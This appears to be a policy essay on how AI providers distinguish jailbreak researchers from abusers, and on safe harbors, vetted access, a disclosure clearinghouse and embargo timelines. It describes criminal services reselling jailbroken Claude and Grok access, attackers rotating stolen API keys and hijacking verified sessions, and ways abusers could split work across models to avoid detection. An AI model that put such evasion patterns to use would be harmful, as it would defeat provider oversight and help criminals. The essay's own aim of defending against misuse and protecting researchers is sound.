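Anthropic knew who had found the bypass that led to Fable 5's withdrawal because Amazon told it. Providers usually have much less information. Their monitoring flags an account that seems to have got past a safeguard, and an employee has to work out whether the user is testing the model, amusing themselves or planning to hurt someone.

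### Why the prompt settles little

A tester who wants a realistic result has to send roughly what an abuser would send. The biology bounties even require it.

A similar problem arises with hacking. Professional testers deliberately imitate attackers, breaking into systems and writing exploits with the owner's permission. According to Anthropic, legitimate cases differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A provider can't verify either from a prompt alone, because anyone could type a false claim.

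Skill isn't much of a clue either. In a September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's investigators write that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation. With AI, one person can run attacks that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. A clumsy jailbreak may equally come from a curious teenager or from an abuser who copied it off a forum.

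### Trim's scanner

The hacking tool that Trim, a Russian-speaking criminal, built on jailbroken Claude models looks fairly ordinary, and security companies sell similar products legally. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes an automated scanner that checks a website for weaknesses and produces a polished PDF report in under ten minutes. It runs fourteen conventional scanning tools alongside the AI models.

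The evidence of abuse lies in how Trim got access and whom he was addressing. His key came from a grey-market reseller. His first post, on a cybercrime forum, greeted "shadow colleagues" and explained how to get Claude to write malware, and he said his income depended on these methods. In June he offered free access to the first fifty testers and looked for partners to help him make money from the tool. (Maor, who works for the security company Cato Networks, dates the first post to March 13, while Mascellino gave March 31 in an article on the same research.)

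Maor doesn't identify any victims, so the case against Trim is that he offered criminals a way past the safeguards. That is enough to justify closing an account, but Anthropic's logs would have contained little evidence of the offer. They would probably have shown a key, perhaps registered to somebody else, sending website data for analysis. To catch someone like Trim, a provider also has to read the forums or listen to security companies that do.

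### Kriminal's customers

The chatbot Kriminal runs on jailbroken access to Grok, though its operators advertised it on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API." ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes how a security company's researchers found a list of Kriminal's suppliers in its website's public code. The code lists Grok as the main engine for every chat, models from Mistral and Meta for specialized tasks, and Claude for long documents.

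The plainest sign of abuse is that Kriminal charges people to get past safeguards and advertises this to criminals. Subscriptions start at $12.99 a month, and the most expensive plan includes an AI persona for social engineering and constructing identities. Customers can also buy dossiers compiled from public sources for less than a dollar each. ThreatDown interprets another persona, described in the code as tracing assets and money flows, as a tool for money laundering. That is less convincing, because a fraud investigator would want the same thing.

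Kriminal adds the same block of instructions to every request, which xAI could in principle detect. A researcher testing whether a jailbreak is universal also adds the same text to many different requests, so repetition alone is weak evidence of abuse. But the researcher usually works through a fixed list of questions and then stops. Kriminal claims more than 2,300 active users, whose requests would be unrelated to one another and would continue for months.

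Each supplier sees only part of the operation. The payment company, for instance, can see that someone paid but not what they bought. Grok's rules prohibit jailbreaking and reselling, but SiliconANGLE found no public statement on whether anyone had acted against the accounts behind Kriminal. The problem extends beyond one website, since most criminal AI services depend on jailbreaks or on repackaging existing models, according to Rapid7 (2026).

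### When the victims appear in the logs

Anthropic had much stronger evidence in its September report, which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Many of the attackers used Claude as an agent to carry out the work, so the company could evidently see whom they attacked and what they took.

No researcher needs to steal data or extort anyone to test a model. Some of the attackers appeared to belong to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money not to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and posted it publicly to pressure the company into paying. A French-speaking activist stole about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

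In a third case, a group in the Chinese city of Changsha used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products and tested the results in its own lab. Anyone who saw only those sessions could easily have mistaken the group for ordinary security researchers. But in other sessions, the group took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It targeted about fifty organizations in all.

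Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report doesn't show how often its investigators can't tell whether an account belongs to an abuser. Some of these attackers also may not have needed a jailbreak.

This kind of evidence is also mostly limited to harm done on computers. Someone who wants to grow a pathogen would do the rest of the work in a laboratory, where the provider can't see it. The logs would contain only questions, and a biology bounty participant might have asked the same ones.

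### How the other signals mislead

The most useful clue inside a conversation is probably what someone does after the safeguard fails. A tester tends to move on to another standard question or measure how often the jailbreak works. An abuser wants to use the answer, so they are more likely to ask follow-up questions about a practical problem. But a conscientious tester may press for detail because bounties reward complete answers, and a hobbyist may keep going out of curiosity. An abuser can also hide their purpose by taking the follow-up questions to a different model. Trim's tool and Kriminal already divide their work among models from several companies.

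Volume and persistence mainly distinguish serious users from casual ones. The Changsha group ran research around the clock, but a university lab might do the same. An abuser who has bought a finished jailbreak may need only a few dozen requests and can spread them over several weeks.

A stolen key is strong evidence against whoever is using it, if the company knows it is stolen. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyzed one batch of stolen data, released in August 2026, from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The batch contained thousands of working login tokens for technology and AI companies, and dozens of valid API keys. The French-speaking activist rotated through stolen keys so that the attacks blended in with the real owners' traffic.

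A cheap key or a second account doesn't prove bad intent. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that criminals resell free sign-up credits for Claude and ChatGPT at a fraction of the official price. Some buyers may just want a discount. One group in Anthropic's report cheated such customers by connecting them to a different model and stealing their Claude logins. Many honest people have one account for work and another for home.

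Selling a jailbreak can be legal, as when someone sells one to Mozilla's 0DIN program. The provider has to find out who the buyers are and what the seller has promised them, because an abuser can give a product the same name an honest company would. Trim, for example, called his a "pentest" (penetration testing) checker.

Attacking a real company looks much worse, but penetration testers do it every day under contract. The provider can't see the contract, so an abuser can invent one. Even proof of past bounty payments would not rule out abuse. One of the ShinyHunters attackers claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted.

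A verified name or employer lets the provider hold someone responsible, but it is weaker evidence of what that person intends. One member of the Changsha group had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Criminals can also use someone else's identity. A Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report lured people into completing a genuine identity check, then took over the verified session. Many hobbyists have no relevant employer, and some of the best-known, like Pliny, work under a pseudonym.

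Some of the best evidence comes from outside the account. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts promoting a sham think tank in August, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company had checked 36 articles on the think tank's website and found that 34 were real papers credited to the wrong people. That case involved no jailbreak, but an investigator could check a supposed researcher's publications in the same way.

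### What happens when abusers are rare

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 accounts probe a provider's safeguards and 200 of them belong to abusers. The provider has a very good test that catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

A test that flags 180 of 200 abusers and 5% of the other 9,800 people also flags 490 harmless people. Only 27% of the flagged accounts belong to abusers, so a provider that banned all of them would ban almost three harmless people for every abuser.

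Now suppose the provider applies a second test, based on different evidence, to the flagged accounts. The test flags 80% of the abusers and 10% of the others.

| Accounts | Abusers | Others | Share who are abusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that probe safeguards | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Flagged by the first test | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Flagged by both tests | 144 | 49 | 75% |

The second test removes about 440 harmless people from the list, but it also removes 36 abusers. The first test had already missed 20, so 56 of the 200 abusers escape. A quarter of the people still on the list have done nothing worse than break the rule against jailbreaking.

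The 75% figure assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If the first flags detailed harmful answers and the second flags heavy use, a professional tester could easily be flagged by both. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the 490 harmless people instead of a tenth, the final list would contain 245 harmless people and 144 abusers, so only 37% of the people on it would be abusers.

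The provider also has to guess how many abusers there are. If there were only 50 among the 10,000, about 42% of those flagged by the original two tests would be abusers. A company whose tests worked well in a trial with many known criminals might then be surprised by how many ordinary users complain.

The provider's response should depend on the likely harm as well as the percentage. At 27%, it could reasonably block a dangerous answer or have a person review the account, since neither would inconvenience a harmless user much. Closing accounts on the same evidence would lead to many more mistaken bans like the one over a Samsung television. Even at 75%, the provider would need a working appeals process for the 49 harmless users.

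### Checking people in advance

Providers can avoid some of the guesswork by vetting people before they do sensitive work. OpenAI and Anthropic let approved security professionals use their models with looser safeguards. Many such professionals have frequently been refused by ordinary models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

| Program | Who can apply | What it is for |
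|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Analyzing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | Testing power grids, flight systems and the like |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies, governments | Finding and patching flaws, analyzing malware |
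| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals, companies, governments | Testing exploits with specialized models |
| OpenAI, biology access | Organizations | Biology and life-science research |

An individual applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, must describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access takes at least two weeks and requires much more, including background checks on staff. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

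OpenAI also checks individuals' government ID, along with other signals such as the state of their device. Since September 1, 2026, these users have needed a passkey stored on a physical device to keep their access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey makes it much harder for a criminal to take over a verified account, but OpenAI can't tell from it whether the account's owner has since decided to misuse their access.

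Approved members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't resell their access. OpenAI says in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that it also considers whether an applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem," which presumably favors people with a track record. Approval for one tier doesn't guarantee access to every model. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI's newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers.

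The rules for biology are stricter. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organizations, and the proposed work must fit the organization's mission. The organization must put someone in charge of insider threats, report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover certain costs if somebody breaks the terms. Anthropic's Fable models still blocked professional biology questions when the company published *Expanding support for scientists* in August. The company was working with the US government to set up an access program for life scientists and had just begun enrolling participants. This caution makes sense because a provider can learn little about a biologist's intentions from logs.

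These programs leave out many harmless people. An independent biologist can't join OpenAI's program, and a freelance penetration tester can get only Anthropic's lowest tier. Hobbyists who won't give their real names can't join. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, and considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access.

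These programs also do little for people who study jailbreaks, because both companies' rules against unauthorized jailbreaking still apply to approved members. A member of Anthropic's program can have Claude analyze malware but still can't freely test whether its remaining safeguards work. Vetted access mainly helps people who would otherwise have jailbroken a model to do their normal work.

The Russian-speaking group that took over identity checks also tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed. Anthropic says other groups have tried to get restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programs. OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse."

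### What applying or reporting reveals

A provider can learn something from a person's decision to apply, because applying is usually a greater burden for an abuser than for a researcher. A researcher gives up some time and privacy, while an abuser has to either attach a real name to conduct they may later want to deny or acquire somebody else's identity. Anthropic also generally requires members to let it keep their data to look for misuse, which should bother a criminal more than a malware analyst.

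Some honest people can easily get approval for sensitive security work. AppSec Santa (2026) published a researcher's account of hitting Claude's safeguards in the morning and getting Anthropic's approval the same afternoon. If everyone with a good reason to do such work could get approval this easily, a person who kept using jailbreaks instead would look fairly suspicious.

But people have innocent reasons not to apply. In late October 2026, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Johnson reports that some members feared this would help train a competitor to their businesses. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, later said members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Members who left the program over the first message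 may have been protecting their businesses.

Reporting a jailbreak is stronger evidence of good intentions, because an abuser who depends on the jailbreak loses it when the provider fixes it. Suppose that, among the same 10,000 accounts, 30% of the harmless users report what they found before the provider contacts them, but only 2% of the abusers do. The provider would receive reports from 2,940 harmless users and four abusers, so anyone who reported would almost certainly be harmless.

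Failing to report, however, is almost no evidence of abuse. Of the 7,056 people who don't report anything, 196 (2.8%) are abusers, barely more than the 2% the provider started with. Most hobbyists have no obvious place to send a report.

Abusers could imitate this signal too, especially if reporting protected people from a ban. They could report a jailbreak that was already circulating, or one they had replaced with something better. They might also wait for a warning and then claim they had been doing research all along.

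A provider can check some of this by comparing the date of the report with the date of its first warning and by asking for the complete prompt. It can also watch what the person does after reporting. A researcher has little reason to keep extracting harmful answers once the provider has the method, except to test the fix. An abuser who reported only for protection would probably want to carry on, perhaps through a different account.

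## Would a safe harbor protect researchers without sheltering abusers?

A provider that wants to protect people who report jailbreaks has to decide who gets that protection and how they can lose it. Software companies usually do this with a safe harbor, a published promise not to take action against researchers who follow certain rules. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue, while a technical one is a promise not to suspend accounts for good-faith research, or to promptly restore any that are suspended.

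### The 2024 proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to offer both kinds of safe harbor and drafted wording the companies could adopt.

In the legal part of a safe harbor, a company promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure rules. It treats the research as authorized under the anti-hacking law, makes no claim under the rule against bypassing digital locks, and waives its terms of service as far as the research requires. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

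Under the technical part, the company makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts for such research. It can't use possible harm to its business as a reason to restrict a project. It also offers an appeal and restores accounts it has wrongly penalized.

Both parts cover attempts to get anything the usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks. In return, researchers test only the systems the company has listed, promptly report what they find, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They must not disrupt the service or harm its users. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

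A company can't promise that prosecutors won't charge a researcher. Some outputs, especially certain images, are illegal to generate even for a test, and Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidance on those.

### Who decides what counts as good faith?

In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered removing that discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor, because otherwise a company that disliked a finding could accuse the researcher of bad faith. Under their proposal, researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary.

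Decisions about bans need to be faster, and the proposal suggests two ways to make them. A university or nonprofit could approve researchers in advance, give them access through its own API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the company could suspend an account first and let the researcher appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer.

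Longpre and colleagues also sketched a mixture of the two, in which researchers register a project in advance, giving their names, institution, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics they plan to test. When monitoring flags an account, the company looks for a registration and can suspend the account if there is none. Otherwise, it checks whether it recognizes the institution, whether the violations fit the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. If the company is still worried, it can suspend the account and contact the researcher's supervisor. An appeal might take 30 days.

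This is far from immunity, because a provider could still immediately cut off someone who registered to study chemical weapons and then started writing ransomware. But 30 days without access could ruin a project with a deadline, so the provider would need to resolve simple cases much sooner.

### The suspensions behind the proposal

Longpre and colleagues reported that by March 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done so most often. Longpre and colleagues described only one case in detail, that of Reid Southen, an artist who had shown that Midjourney could reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning, and users suspended this way could lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

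Southen also co-wrote the paper, and he was testing for plagiarism rather than jailbreaking. The paper withholds most of the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity. It is good evidence that suspensions happened, but not of how common they were.

The team also compared the policies of seven companies. None had a safe harbor that fully covered research on how a model behaves, as opposed to ordinary security research. OpenAI came closest. It added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere let people attack its models if they immediately reported any forbidden output. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have an appeals process.

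Appeals have improved since then, and both Anthropic and Google now accept them. The safe harbors have changed much less.

### What providers promise today

Anthropic's current promise covers conventional security flaws. In its bug bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic says it won't take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination," make a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but on the same page Anthropic asks people who find one to email it enough detail to reproduce the problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, also excludes jailbreaks while inviting people to report them by email. Neither document contains any promise about accounts.

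Someone who accepts that invitation therefore sends Anthropic proof that they broke its usage policy, without a clear promise that the company won't act on that proof. Anthropic never restricted AIM-Nelson's account after months of reports, and it may well intend to leave such people alone, which it could state in one sentence.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated in November 2025, welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" but leaves the detailed rules to the bounty program. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty, and its policy on numbering security flaws directs people who find jailbreaks to unnamed "dedicated channels." The company's 2024 promise to protect academic safety research is hard to reconcile with its November 2026 ban on unsolicited safety testing, so a researcher who relied on that promise today would be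 taking a risk.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting flaws, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, so any safe harbor attached to those programs probably doesn't protect someone who reports a jailbreak. Smaller companies are often worse prepared. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of the 264 companies it examined had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

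Companies that have promised to protect researchers have mostly promised not to sue them. They were unlikely to sue anyway, and they have kept the right to ban researchers, which they do use.

Companies can also withdraw a voluntary promise whenever they like. In June 2024 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that Congress pass a law creating a safe harbor for generative AI research.

### HackerOne's ready-made terms

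In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that explicitly includes "safety bypasses," a term broad enough to cover jailbreaks. Companies that adopt it agree to refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized work.

HackerOne's terms are better for researchers than Anthropic's because a company isn't supposed to decide by itself that someone acted in bad faith, and it can't remove the protection later over a disagreement. If the two sides can't agree, they are meant to look to common practice in security research. But HackerOne doesn't provide a judge, so a stubborn company could still get its way.

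The protection covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so a startup that builds its product on Claude presumably can't give anyone permission to jailbreak Claude itself. Adopting the terms also doesn't change which flaws a program accepts, so a company could display the badge and still exclude jailbreaks. HackerOne discusses legal action in its explanation but doesn't mention suspended accounts.

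No leading AI developer appears to have announced that it has adopted the terms. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for conventional security research by default in new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. In May 2026, the AI safe harbor field in Anthropic's program was blank. That same month, Anthropic closed its previous disclosure program, which had included the older safe harbor, and the field for that version was blank in the replacement bounty program. A blank field doesn't mean Anthropic refused the terms, and the company may have changed it since. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond to a reporter's request for comment for CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

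### Abusers who claim to be researchers

The obvious objection to a safe harbor is that abusers will say they were doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on conduct, which somebody examines afterwards, so falsely claiming to be a researcher wouldn't protect an abuser.

A company can wait a year to sue, but waiting to ban someone is riskier, because a person using a jailbreak to plan an attack may need only a few weeks of access. A sensible technical safe harbor would therefore let the provider block dangerous answers and pause an account at once. The provider would promise to review the case quickly and restore access for people who had followed the rules.

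In the previous section's invented example, two tests flagged 144 abusers and 49 harmless people. Suppose the provider restores access for everyone who reported their jailbreak before it contacted them, and that 30% of the harmless people and 2% of the abusers had done so. About 15 harmless people and three abusers would regain access.

Once abusers learned that sending a report would protect them, more of them would send one. If 20% of abusers did, the provider would restore accounts for about 29 of them, almost twice as many as it would restore for harmless people.

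The provider can limit abuse of the safe harbor by protecting only people who disclose the complete method they used, which it can check against its logs. An abuser who wanted protection would have to reveal a working jailbreak. They could keep a second one in reserve, but would lose protection if they used it. Some abusers would still get their accounts back, and the provider would have to keep watching them.

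A safe harbor also needs rules on when people lose it. Anthropic and HackerOne already exclude extortion. Using the harmful answers, or continuing to collect them after reporting the jailbreak, should end the protection too. Selling the jailbreak is harder to write a rule for because some buyers, such as Mozilla's 0DIN program, are legitimate. A provider could allow sales to a buyer that agrees to share the method with the provider within a few days, and withdraw protection from anyone who sells to people who want to use the jailbreak.

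### Dangerous answers on a researcher's computer

Another objection is that weapon instructions are dangerous no matter who obtains them. A professor is much less likely than a terrorist to follow them, but thieves can steal a professor's laptop, and a careless researcher might post too much.

The 2024 proposal's rule about personal data could also apply here. Researchers would stop once they had enough to show the problem, report it and delete the dangerous parts. Anthropic's rules for software flaws already limit testers to what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. This limit is hard to follow with a universal jailbreak, which has to work on many questions. But the tester could get one or two answers and submit the prompt, and the provider could run the remaining questions itself.

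Deleting everything would leave the researcher with no evidence if the company denied the finding. Keeping redacted answers, like the ones Barton-Cooper sent to xAI, is a reasonable compromise when the company behaves well. An independent party who could securely keep the full version would help in a dispute.

### Vetting everyone, or only insiders

Providers can't investigate every customer who might be a researcher, but if they review people after suspending them, they need to look only at those who appeal. Anthropic already overturns tens of thousands of bans on appeal, so it can evidently review appeals in large numbers, though perhaps without much care for each one.

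Approving people in advance takes more work. Universities could share that work, but an institution that is held responsible for misuse will probably approve people it already knows.

Longpre and colleagues criticized the companies' access programs for much the same reason. Researchers had a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get in, and outsiders sometimes never heard back. But under the safe harbor they sketched, a company could suspend anyone who hadn't registered through a recognized institution. Pliny and most hobbyists couldn't register, so the favoritism would partly shift from companies to universities.

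The legal half of the proposal avoids this because it protects anyone who follows the rules. A provider could treat accounts the same way. Registration would earn a faster review, but an unregistered hobbyist who had reported the full method, kept it private and stopped there could get an account back by meeting the same criteria. Checking unregistered people would take the provider longer, and some would give up waiting.

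Nobody seems to have measured whether a safe harbor leads to more reports or more abuse. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their proposal needed this evidence, but few companies have offered enough protection for anyone to collect it.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

A safe harbor leaves each provider in charge of its own reports. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse that would stand between the people who find jailbreaks and the companies that have to fix them. It would work like this:

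1. A researcher or an ordinary user submits a jailbreak, at any time of year. The clearinghouse checks who they are and has them sign a limited confidentiality agreement.
2. It grades the jailbreak on a single scale that all the leading developers helped to write. Outside specialists check whether the answers are really dangerous.
3. It tells every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and an embargo begins. Meanwhile it helps the companies share repairs, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
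4. When the embargo ends, it helps the finder publish with credit and pays a bounty from money the companies have contributed. It also publishes figures on how many jailbreaks people found, how severe they were and how long each model took to fix.

This would stop a company from quietly downgrading a finding or sitting on it indefinitely, and a report of a jailbreak that worked on six models would reach all six companies. Officials who were told of a finding would also get an independent severity rating, which they didn't have when they heard about Fable 5 in June.

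The clearinghouse would also have weaknesses. It would hold working jailbreaks that abusers would want to steal. The companies would fund the bounties, so they could threaten to leave if they disliked the grades. Identity checks would deter people who work under a pseudonym, unless the clearinghouse kept their names from the companies.

The proposal also doesn't include a promise that participating companies will leave submitters' accounts alone. A finder would still have broken the provider's rules before contacting the clearinghouse. The clearinghouse could reasonably require member companies to offer a technical safe harbor.

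Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each company to publish its grading criteria now rather than wait for a new institution, and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals. If the company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would count in published statistics. This would be fairly cheap and would reveal habitual undergrading.

### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

Part of this already exists in FLARE-AI, the free tool that sends reports to CERT/CC. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. They found that the organizations receiving reports rarely share them.

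*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a tool for reporting AI flaws in eight steps. Only six fields are required, and up to 30 more appear if relevant. The tool suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. According to the paper, contacting a dozen organizations separately could take a day or more.

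The first step includes a question about child sexual abuse material. If there is any, the tool won't accept it and directs the person to the authorities, because possessing or sending it can be a crime.

CERT/CC, the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon, handles reports through the system it already uses for software flaws. Its specialists review each report and, if it seems serious enough, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that they can also issue a public advisory and a CVE number, the standard label for a known security flaw. OpenAI does not assign CVE numbers to jailbreaks, so CERT/CC may have to decide whether a jailbreak deserves one.

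FLARE-AI launched on July 1 as a demonstration that could deliver reports directly to only a few organizations. For the rest, it gave the reporter a file and a list of suggested recipients. Anthropic and Google had commented on the design, but that didn't commit them to accepting reports. The project doesn't seem to have published any results since, such as how many jailbreaks people have reported or whether it led a company to fix one sooner.

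Even when it works fully, FLARE-AI will do only part of the clearinghouse's job. It doesn't pay anyone or protect their account.

### How long should an embargo last?

Both the safe harbor and the clearinghouse depend on a date after which the finder can publish. Software researchers have often used 90 days, but that is changing. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 16, 2026) shortened the deadlines the company gives others when it finds flaws in their software.

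| Step | Current limit | From January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Going to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Releasing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

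Anthropic's two reasons are that AI can help write the repair and that a flaw found with one model is increasingly likely to be found by someone using another. If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 10% each month, it is 27% over three months. At 40% a month, it rises to 78%, so a flaw meant to stay secret for 90 days will probably leak or be found again before the 90 days are up. Anthropic still allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run power grids.

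These deadlines don't apply when an outsider reports a flaw to Anthropic. In its bounty rules, the company asks that person to say nothing until it gives written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. Anthropic says it supports the person's right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but from January it will give other companies 30 days to fix a serious flaw without setting a limit for itself.

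A 30-day embargo looks feasible for many jailbreaks. Anthropic deployed a new classifier about three weeks after Amazon reported its method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. AIM-Nelson, who waited 94 days, could have published in mid-March under such an embargo instead of in late May, or could have gone to CERT/CC after 15 days without a proper answer.

There are also reasons to be more careful about publishing jailbreaks than software flaws. People who run flawed software can often protect themselves by installing a patch or switching off the affected feature, but ordinary users can do nothing about a jailbreak in ChatGPT. The full prompt can also remain useful to abusers after the embargo, because fixes sometimes fail.

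An embargo could set separate dates for describing a jailbreak and releasing its prompt. After 30 days, the finder could say which models were affected, how serious the problem was and whether the company had fixed it. The prompt could stay private until the fix had survived further testing, or permanently if the prompt produced instructions for a biological weapon. Withholding the prompt would make the work harder to reproduce, but researchers could still publish a description before interest in the model faded.
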